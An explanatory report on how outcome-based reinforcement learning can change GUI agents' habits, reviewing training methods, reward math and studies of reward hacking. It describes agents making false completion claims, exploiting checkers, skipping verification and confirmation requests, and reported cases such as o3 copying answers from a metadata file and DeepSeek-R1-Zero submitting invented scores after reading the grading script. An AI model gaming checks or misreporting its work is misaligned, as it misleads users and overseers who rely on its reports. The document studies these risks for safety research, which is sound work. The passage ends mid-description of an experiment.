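# Unwanted behaviors that GUI agents acquire during outcome-based reinforcement learning

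## How GUI agents are trained with rewards for outcomes

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface (GUI), the same windows, buttons and menus that people use. It receives screenshots and outputs clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. Much software can be operated only through its GUI. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the examples of old business systems in finance and healthcare and closed applications that outside programs cannot call. Developers now train many GUI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the result, so it may not reflect other changes in the agent's behavior as its success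 rate rises.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user has a spreadsheet open and asks the agent to change cell B7 to 450 and save the file. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. It writes a few lines of reasoning and one action, here a click at the pixel coordinates of B7. The computer carries out the click and returns a new screenshot. The agent then types 450, presses Enter, presses Ctrl+S and answers a dialog box about the file format. It might close and reopen the file to check that the new number is there. It ends the attempt with an action that means "done". The sequence of screens and actions is called a *trajectory*.

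The screen shows only part of the machine's state. Files, databases, network connections and application memory also affect the outcome, and the agent has to infer them from pixels, so Hu and colleagues describe GUI tasks as partially observable. In the example, the screen can show 450 in B7 while the file on disk still holds the old number. The agent's record of earlier steps is also incomplete. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes a desktop agent that works from screenshots alone and keeps at most 20 of them. For older steps, it has only the text of its reasoning and actions. The agent takes about 14 turns per task on a benchmark of everyday desktop work and about 219 on one of long workflows.

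Stopping is one of the actions an agent can choose. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of desktop tasks that many groups now use for both testing and training, adds three special actions to the mouse and keyboard actions: WAIT, DONE for a finished task, and FAIL for a task that the agent judges infeasible. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a similar set of phone tasks, has a "status" action for reporting that a task is finished or infeasible.

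Newer agents also have an action for turning to the user. Qwen-CUA's actions include `terminate`, with a status of success or failure, and `call_user`, for requesting information or confirmation. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes another Alibaba agent, which has an `ask_user` action alongside clicking and typing. A person can take over from this agent for logins, payments and permissions. In *OS-MAP* (2025), a test suite for computer-using agents, agents use `CALL_USER` to have the user enter an account name or password.

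The model generates all of these actions as text. The probability that it generates `terminate`, `call_user` or a click depends on the instruction and the history so far, and training can raise or lower that probability. In *Qwen-CUA*, the updates apply to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model generates in its reasoning and action calls, with no separate rule for requests for confirmation.

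### Imitation first, then trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs an agent that already succeeds sometimes, so developers usually start with *imitation training*, in which they fine-tune a vision-language model (one that handles both text and images) on recorded trajectories. For *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled about 8,000 desktop tasks, had several other models attempt them, and kept only the successful trajectories. They then trained their own model to reproduce the more than 180,000 correct steps in those trajectories. The Qwen-CUA team also recorded people working on personal desktops. Those recordings show people recovering from mistakes and checking the final state, so the agent can learn a habit of checking at this stage. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier stage of continued pre-training on tutorials, videos and demonstrations.

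If an agent is trained only by imitation, one wrong click can take it to a screen that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Hu and colleagues note that if the agent errs with probability ε at each of H steps, the cumulative error can grow as H²ε in the worst case. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on the situations its own actions lead to. One model that Lai and colleagues tested on OSWorld solved 15.2% of tasks untrained, 31.9% after imitation, 42.0% after a first phase of reinforcement learning and 45.8% after a later phase.

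In this second stage the agent practises on live software, and every attempt changes it. Before the agent can retry the spreadsheet task, for example, the old number has to be put back in B7. OSWorld therefore runs each task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved as a snapshot and restored. AndroidWorld uses an emulated Pixel 6 phone and sets its clock to the same minute of October 15, 2023 before each task. UI-TARS-2 uses several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and the Qwen-CUA team built about 40,000 tasks and ran up to 2,000 environments at once. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* adds more than 100 physical phones, because agents that do well in simulation often fail on real devices.

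Researchers also use both environments as benchmarks. OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. In 2024, the best model that Xie and colleagues tested solved 12.24% of them, while people solved about 72%. By August 2026, Qwen-CUA had reached 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps, with new names, dates and numbers for each run. In 2024, the best agent solved 30.6% of these tasks, while people solved 80%. UI-TARS-2 reached 73.3% a year later.

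### Programs and models as checkers

When the agent stops or runs out of steps, a *checker* determines whether the task succeeded. The *outcome reward* is the checker's score for the result of a trajectory, regardless of how the agent reached it. The score is commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure, though some tasks give partial credit. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENVS*, a study of training for desktop agents, that a failed trajectory often doesn't show which action went wrong.

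Many checkers are ordinary programs that read the system's state. For a spreadsheet task, OSWorld's program typically fetches the final file and compares it with a reference copy, or looks up particular settings in it. For the AndroidWorld task of sending a text message, the program searches the phone's message database for the right number and text. Such programs can check facts that never appear on the screen, and they accept any path to the right result. But they miss errors that their authors didn't think to test for. If the comparison covers only cell values, an agent that changes cell B7 as required but also deletes a chart gets a full score. Some OSWorld tasks have a routine that saves the file after the agent has stopped, so an agent that forgot to save could score the same as one that remembered. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on phone agents, reports 13 AndroidWorld tasks with problems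 in their design or scoring.

Writing a program to check every task is slow, and programs can't read the state of many apps. The alternative is a *model judge*, a vision-language model that receives the instruction and screenshots from the attempt and returns a verdict. According to *VeriCUA* (2026), program checkers are precise but brittle and hard to scale, while a passive judge can verify only what its observations show. The judge may also receive only some of the screenshots. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a phone agent with model judges, an attempt can run to 50 steps, but the proposed judge receives at most ten screenshots. If none of the ten screenshots from the spreadsheet task showed the reopened file, the judge could not verify that the agent had saved it, and judges do sometimes pass failed attempts.

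A judge can be more accurate if it can interact with the system as well as observe it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) lets its judge probe the system without changing it, which raised the accuracy of verdicts on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%, according to *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026). About one verdict in fourteen was still wrong. Training an agent with this judge on 6,000 synthetic tasks raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than the next-best judge achieved.

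### From scores to updates

The dominant algorithm for learning from live attempts, on the account of Hu and colleagues, is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It compares several attempts at the same task with one another. All of them start from the same restored state, but the model samples its actions at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ. Each one then gets an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group:

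advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the agent attempts the spreadsheet task eight times and the checker gives five attempts a 1 and three a 0, the mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each success gets 0.375 ÷ 0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each failure gets −0.625 ÷ 0.484 ≈ −1.29. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones, in proportion to these numbers and within limits that keep a single update from changing the model too much.

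| Successes in a group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.48 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rarer result in a group gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. When all the rewards are the same, whether from eight successes or eight failures, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The Qwen-CUA team therefore runs eight attempts at each candidate task before training and keeps only the tasks with one to seven successes. Zhou and colleagues likewise use 86 training tasks on which the starting model occasionally succeeds.

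Every step in a trajectory gets the same advantage. In a successful attempt at the spreadsheet task, clicking B7, clicking the wrong menu and reopening the file all get +0.77. In a failed attempt, every step gets −1.29, including the correct ones.

The training method varies between laboratories. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 to each correctly formatted action in a successful attempt and 0 to every other action, then compute the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of all the attempts in a group. *Qwen-CUA* uses groups of 16 and soft adaptive policy optimization, a relative of GRPO that computes the advantage with the same formula but limits the size of updates more smoothly. The UI-TARS-2 team uses the older proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares an attempt's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with the rewards of a group.

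### What a rising success rate leaves out

The main figure reported for a training run is the average reward. In the final reinforcement learning run for Qwen-CUA, the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 over 800 updates. Four changes in behavior could accompany such a rise. The agent may take fewer *checking steps*, actions taken only to find out whether earlier actions worked, such as reopening the saved file. It may make more *false completion claims*, reporting success when the file still holds the old number. It may find a *checker exploit*, an action that earns the reward without doing what the user asked, such as putting a file that passes the comparison where the program looks for it and leaving the user's spreadsheet unchanged. It may also make fewer *confirmation requests*, pauses in which it asks the user to approve a specific action, such as overwriting the original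 file, before taking it.

The success rate may not show any of this. An agent that stops checking its work gets the same score as long as the final file is correct. A failure on an ordinary task scores 0 whether or not the agent admits it. OSWorld rewards admitting failure only on its 30 infeasible tasks. For example, a hypothetical agent might solve 60 of 100 tasks, honestly report failure on 30 and falsely claim success on the other 10. If after more training it solved 70 and claimed success on all 100, its success rate would rise by ten percentage points, but its false claims would triple from 10 to 30.

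A checker exploit is even harder to spot, because it counts as a success and pushes the training curve up. A skipped confirmation request is hard to detect from the final state, because if the user would have said yes, the file looks the same whether or not the agent asked. The Qwen-CUA team trains on some tasks with a simulated user who answers questions, but the reward still depends on the final state, so asking a question increases the reward only when the answer leads to a better result.

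## Why a reward for outcomes can change how an agent works

An outcome reward has no term for checking work, reporting honestly or asking permission, but it can still change how often an agent does these things. Training raises or lowers the probability of whole trajectories, and these habits are parts of trajectories. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the size of the change. Give each trajectory a score s for some trait, such as 1 if the agent reopens the saved file and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the trajectory's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Since ω averages 1 over the old model's trajectories, the change in the average trait score is

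E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The Price equation from evolutionary biology also describes how reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a habit. If half of the trajectories include reopening the file, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9, the share of trajectories with this habit rises from 50% to 55%. The increase is the same whether reopening the file caused the higher reward or only occurred alongside it.

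Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Agreeing had worked on average in training, and the model kept doing it on questions where it always failed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

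For an outcome reward to change a habit, the agent must show the habit in some attempts and not in others. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO mathematically, and in that model a behavior with zero probability stays at zero. GUI agents can easily show this variation, since their attempts at the same task differ. The habit must also be associated with higher or lower reward, or drift for some other reason. Training must also run long enough, with nothing holding the model close to its starting point.

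A habit can become tied to reward when the checker mistakenly rewards an unwanted behavior or penalizes a useful one. A useful behavior may also have no effect on reward, in which case its frequency can drift.

### Unwanted behavior that earns a reward

Suppose a judge accepts true successes at rate b and failures at rate a, and an attempt truly succeeds with probability p. The expected reward is

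bp + a(1 − p) = a + (b − a)p

If a and b are the same whatever the agent does, two behaviors with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ differ in expected reward by (b − a)(p₁ − p₂). As long as b is larger than a, the behavior that succeeds more often still earns more reward, though the errors make the difference smaller. Rad and colleagues find that GRPO needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress when b − a = 0.5. They also find that the model learns nothing when b − a is zero and gets worse when it is negative.

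Experiments with random errors mostly agree with the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers, mainly in mathematics and programming. In one, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But a different model collapsed with 30% flipped, a rate at which the formula predicts only slower learning.

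The result changes if a depends on what the agent writes. In an invented example, the agent completes the spreadsheet task 60% of the time however it words its final report, and the judge accepts 90% of true successes. The judge also accepts 45% of failures that end with a confident claim of completion, but only 10% of those that end with an admission of doubt. The average rewards are then:

- confident claim: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.72
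- admission of doubt: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.58

The agent earns 0.14 more by claiming success than by admitting doubt, and the whole difference comes from failed attempts. Admitting doubt would earn as much only if the agent succeeded in 77.5% of the attempts that end with an admission. The difference shrinks as the agent improves, falling to 0.035 when the success rate is 90% for both kinds of report.

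Real judges make errors of this kind. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges overestimated a web agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points when its reasoning was worded confidently. Such errors could be frequent, since *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false positive rates above 30% for earlier judges.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, using checkers with deliberate faults. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Errors tied to a behavior, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word, did more harm. Gupta and Joshi's review reports that accuracy leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

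The models learned more than the single words. When the word was "python", they wrote code and then gave an arbitrary number as the answer. When it was "Certainly", they put it before reasoning that was still mostly correct. Egashira and colleagues attribute the outcome to how common the rewarded behavior is at the start and how compatible it is with true success. A common behavior that conflicts with success leads to collapse, while a common one that is compatible with it tends to spread as accuracy levels off. Rare behaviors that conflict with success die out.

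An agent can add a confident completion report to a bad attempt as easily as to a good one, so such a report seems closer to "Certainly" than to "python". If the comparison holds, false claims of completion could spread without a collapse in the success rate that would reveal them.

Some faulty checkers do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examine flaws already present in the tests for a set of programming exercises. They report that these flaws inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out tests, and that the model's rate of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. They also report that the model never learned to exploit an artificial trigger that worked only half the time. That result is a reason not to read too much into the 45% in the example above.

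In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. A model uses the same weights for every task, so training on tasks that reject a wrong answer also makes that answer less likely on a task that rewards it. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and varied how many of the problems accepted the same wrong answer. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong started at 12.8%. It fell to 2.5% when only one problem accepted the wrong answer and rose to 16.0% when all 64 did. That rise was within the margin of error, but at three times the learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the wrong answer made almost no difference.

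An agent can end almost any attempt with "The file is saved and the task is complete", whereas a faulty program that passes one exercise's tests is usually useless on the next exercise. On this account, a judge that can be swayed by confident wording on most tasks is a greater risk than a checker with a gap in one spreadsheet comparison. Li and colleagues also find that the threshold for a behavior to grow rises with the model's overall pass rate, so training could spread a behavior early on and suppress it later.

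### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a judge's error rates are known, it is possible to adjust the reward for them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, do this for UI-TARS, the predecessor of UI-TARS-2. Their judge receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their 7,560 synthetic tasks to estimate its error rates on each operating system, and then replace its verdict r, which is 0 or 1, with

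corrected reward = (r − a) ÷ (b − a)

The average verdict is a + (b − a)p, so the average corrected reward equals p, the true success rate. For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, an accepted attempt gets a corrected reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate model for each operating system with PPO and measured these success rates:

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
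|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

On average, models trained with the corrected reward had success rates 12.6 points higher than the untrained model and 5.1 points higher than models trained on raw verdicts. When one model was trained for all three systems, the correction added only about 1.6 points.

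It is not obvious why the correction helps. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, so an accepted attempt still ranks above a rejected one. GRPO would cancel the correction completely, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi note that two other corrections are applied after this normalization for that reason. PPO is more sensitive to the scale of the reward. Egashira and colleagues describe a similar correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which may partly explain the benefit here too. Sumyk and Kosovan did not test a reward that was only rescaled.

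A constant correction can't remove an advantage that depends on the agent's wording. Suppose half of the attempts in the invented example end with confident claims and half with admissions of doubt. The judge's average false positive rate is then 27.5%, and b − a is 0.625. The correction divides the confident claim's advantage of 0.14 by 0.625, which increases it to about 0.22.

To remove it, the developer would need a separate false positive rate for each kind of report. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest separate rates for different task families or applications, but those rates would not account for how a report is worded. They also warn that the rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested the two corrections in their review against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

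### Useful behavior that loses reward

Asking before overwriting a file is often what the user would want. In a training environment where nobody answers, the request stalls the attempt, the file stays unchanged and the checker returns 0. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the agent succeeds whenever it goes ahead without asking. The advantages in a group of eight are then:

| Attempts that ask | Advantage of asking | Advantage of going ahead |
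|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

The penalty for each request grows as requests become rarer. Once none of the eight attempts includes a request, the group has no effect on the update, so it can't restore the habit of asking. If some of the attempts that go ahead also fail, the difference between asking and going ahead is smaller, but asking still earns the lowest possible score.

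Egashira and colleagues observed models dropping a behavior for this reason. When one checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then reached almost the same accuracy as with a correct checker. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so one model switched to Chinese and the other added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

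In these experiments, accuracy recovered once the penalized behavior was gone. A GUI agent's success rate could similarly rise as it stops asking for confirmation. A reward that subtracts points for long attempts could also discourage the agent from taking steps to check its work.

### Useful behavior that earns nothing

Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO predicts that the habit of reopening the file will become more or less common during training even if it has no effect on the score. Among equally rewarded ways of doing a task, the most common one becomes more common and the rest become rarer, because the agent samples the most common one more often and so reinforces it more.

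In their equation, a method's share of the successful attempts grows if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the methods' shares. If the agent skips the check in 70% of its successes and makes it in the other 30%, that sum is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Skipping has a share of 0.7, which is larger than 0.58, so the agent skips the check more and more often. An agent that started with the opposite proportions would move toward always checking. The habits an agent learns from imitation training could therefore decide which way it drifts.

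Li and colleagues derive a similar drift, which slows as the pass rate approaches 100%. Both derivations treat each way of answering as a separate option with its own adjustable score. In a real model, the options share weights, so training on other tasks can strengthen or reverse the drift.

Chance also affects which habits an agent keeps. If only two of eight attempts include a check and both fail because a page loads slowly, the update makes checking less likely even though checking didn't cause the failures. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so they would be about 30% smaller in groups of 16, like those used for Qwen-CUA, than in groups of eight. They tend to cancel out over many groups, but a rare habit could disappear before that happens.

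### Why a habit might survive training

Outcome rewards don't necessarily reduce checking, because checking often helps an agent succeed. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time when it reopens the file to check its work and 60% when it doesn't, then under an accurate grader checking has an average advantage of 0.10 over not checking, and training should make it more common. The Price equation leads to the same conclusion.

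How much this protects the habit depends on the tasks. On the OSWorld tasks that save the file automatically, checking for a forgotten save adds no reward. The benefit can also shrink as the agent improves. If it succeeds 92% of the time with a check and 90% without, the advantage has fallen from 0.10 to 0.02, and drift matters more. Honest reports and confirmation requests have less protection because they often don't change the final result.

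Developers can also add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the training objective as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues give the standard result for the best possible model under this objective:

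new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

At this optimum, two behaviors with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, so a checking habit that adds no reward would not become more or less common. A behavior that gets more reward still becomes more common. In the invented example, the odds of a confident claim over an admission of doubt are multiplied by exp(0.14 ÷ β). If the reference model uses each half the time, confident claims rise to about 53% with β = 1, 80% with β = 0.1 and almost 100% with β = 0.01.

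The same multiplier applies to a behavior that raises true success by 0.14 under a perfect checker, so a penalty strong enough to hold back false claims also holds back useful learning. Gupta and Joshi report that, under a KL penalty, even random errors can lower a model's final accuracy, not just delay it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work with automatically checked rewards has generally removed the penalty so that models can move further from their starting point, though some developers keep it for stability. Li and colleagues add that practical training, which takes a limited number of steps on shared weights, can end up far from the theoretical optimum even in how it divides probability among equally rewarded answers.

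Training may also stop before a habit changes much. Egashira and colleagues used an arithmetic checker that accepted answers that were merely close, and within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. In a study of biased judges that Gupta and Joshi review, models began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Qwen-CUA's final run had 800 updates, but these counts are only loosely comparable, because the amount of data in a step and how much it changes the model can vary widely. The evidence also comes mostly from short text answers. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for agents on long tasks, but no studies of how errors in those checkers affect training. Sumyk and Kosovan trained GUI agents with an imperfect judge, but they measured success rates, not whether the agents' habits changed.

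## How to tell that a behavior came from reinforcement learning

An agent acquired a behavior during reinforcement learning if it shows the behavior more often than it would have without that training. Seeing the behavior in a trained agent isn't enough to establish this. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have saved a spreadsheet may have learned to do so from demonstrations that ended too early. If it made such claims in 10% of its attempts before reinforcement learning and still does, reinforcement learning didn't add any, but if the rate rose to 15%, it accounts for a third of the current false claims. Similarly, reinforcement learning reduced a habit, such as reopening the saved file, if the agent does it less often than it otherwise would.

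Comparing the agent with its version from just before reinforcement learning shows the total effect of this stage. Comparing it with an agent trained on the same tasks with a different reward shows how much of that effect depends on the reward. A developer who wants to know whether a better checker would prevent the behavior needs the second comparison.

The answer can also depend on the rate's denominator. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of its failures that it reports as successes rises from 50% to 80%. In 100 attempts, failures fall from 40 to 10 and false claims from 20 to 8, so users see fewer false claims even though the agent has become less honest about its failures.

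### Four kinds of comparison

The most informative of the common designs tests a model on the same tasks before a training run and at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights, during the run. The model's size, pretraining and demonstrations stay the same throughout, so they can't explain a change in its behavior. Comparing sibling models, which share a base model but differ in later training, gives weaker evidence. Comparing unrelated models gives even weaker evidence, and observing misbehavior in a single trained model shows only that the behavior exists.

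| Design | What stays the same | What else could explain the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Starting weights, training tasks, reward, algorithm | Chance in that run, or effects that any further training would have |
| Sibling models | Architecture and pretraining | Any other difference in later training |
| Unrelated models | The test | Size, data, safety training and general ability |
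| One trained model | Nothing to compare | The model may have behaved this way before reinforcement learning |

Comparing checkpoints from one run can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more training. Separating them requires another run from the same starting point with a different reward, and ideally several runs with each reward.

### Sibling models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

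*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of sibling models. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents working through a command shell, a Python interpreter and files, so the results are not about GUI agents. The tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which the agent can do separately or as parts of a longer chain.

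The tasks can be solved honestly but also allow shortcuts. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. It came across a metadata file that already contained them and copied them from there. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checks submissions, inferred that the script never loads the model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. Fixed rules flagged such exploits from logs of commands and file accesses. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found that the rules had wrongly flagged three and missed no exploits.

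DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. After pretraining, V3 went through mainly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits at a rate of 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%) for R1-Zero. Their success rates were close, at 77.8% for V3 and 81.2% for R1-Zero, so a large difference in ability is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

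Each model attempted 40 task instances, ten per family, and 35 chains. The gap also appears in every family, but the figures for each family deserve less weight than the overall gap because they are hard to reconcile with the sample. V3's rate of 0.4% on data pipelines would require more than 200 observations. Ten instances give only 60, even with all six steps counted separately, and the chains add at most 35.

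Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their entire post-training and treats the comparison as observational. R1-Zero was trained from V3's base model, not from V3 itself. The base model might already have used exploits often, in which case V3's fine-tuning suppressed them and R1-Zero's training left them in place. The 13 models tested don't include the base model, so the benchmark can't show whether this happened.

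Less controlled comparisons within the other companies also suggest that reinforcement learning increases exploits. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, o1 6.8% and o3 11.8%, and Thaman classifies o1 and o3 as models trained mainly by extended reinforcement learning. But the low-scoring models also had some reinforcement learning as part of a broader training process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%, compared with 3.9% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Either better safety training or less emphasis on reinforcement learning could explain that difference.

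Exploit rates also depend heavily on the test. When Thaman moved grading files out of reach and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, every model's rate rose, including Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Comparing a GUI agent before and after RL therefore requires identical tasks and checkers, and a rate of zero on easy tasks doesn't rule out the behavior on hard ones.

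### Following models through training

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the main weakness of the DeepSeek comparison because its models had a common starting point. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Each comparison included an imitation-trained baseline, and a much larger model judged the answers.

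One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. Yao and colleagues call it "outcome-only", but it doesn't check whether the answer is right, which outcome rewards for GUI agents are meant to do. The smallest model trained with it earned more and more reward while its answers got worse, ending 0.98 points below the imitation-trained model's on a 10-point scale. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were still worse than before.

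Yao and colleagues define two rates. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of all the trained model's answers that the judge classifies as hacking. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, counting only answers that earned more reward than the imitation-trained model's answer to the same question. In several settings the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the reward hacking rate, and they conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures.

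The overall failure rate and the failure rate among newly rewarded answers can't show on their own that reinforcement learning caused the hacking, because neither subtracts the failures of the earlier, imitation-trained model. Suppose the trained model hacks on 40 of 100 questions, including 25 of the 50 where its reward went up. The failure rate among newly rewarded answers is 50%, higher than the overall rate of 40%. But if the imitation-trained model hacked on 45 of the 100 questions, training reduced hacking. The direct comparisons of answer quality are better evidence that this reward did harm.

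Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a less visible change. They asked whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. As long as everyone wants the same thing, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the user. The researchers therefore had to separate the two in the model's beliefs:

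1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, stating for example that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how often each used double quotation marks.

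The *grader gap* is the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants double quotation marks minus the rate in the other copy. A positive gap means the model follows what it believes the grader wants.

Researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3 that had no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. This comparison is a useful control because, if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, their responses to the other parties should have grown as well. The grader gap clearly increased on short programming problems, but results were mixed on a set of longer agentic ones.

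The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

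The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader wanted, but that doesn't mean it broke promises more often. The fine-tuning itself lowered the early checkpoint's promise-breaking rate under both beliefs, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty, so the 40% and 87% don't measure how promise-breaking changed over the original run.

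*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same group, also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any notion of a grader, while a model that does follow the grader can behave well as long as good behavior is rewarded. For a GUI agent, a larger grader gap would suggest a risk of false completion claims or checker exploits, but researchers would still have to count those directly.

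Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence of growth comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. They did no parallel run with a different reward, so they can't tell which feature of the training caused the change.

### Reinforcement learning or an exploitable reward

Most of these changes could come from a reward that favors cheating, with reinforcement learning only the way the model learns from that reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a relevant control in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They made variants of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by *character training*. This training used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge to teach a short set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. An "assigned-rules" variant learned to follow the rules because its governing document said so, and a "value-grounded"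 variant learned to justify them by American interests.

The researchers trained these models for 50 steps on coding environments in which cheating, such as editing the visible test cases, could earn the reward. As a control, they trained the two variants for 50 steps on ordinary bug fixing, where the grader restored the original tests before scoring, so editing them earned no reward. They measured hacking with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No correct solution can pass such tests, so every pass counts as a hack.

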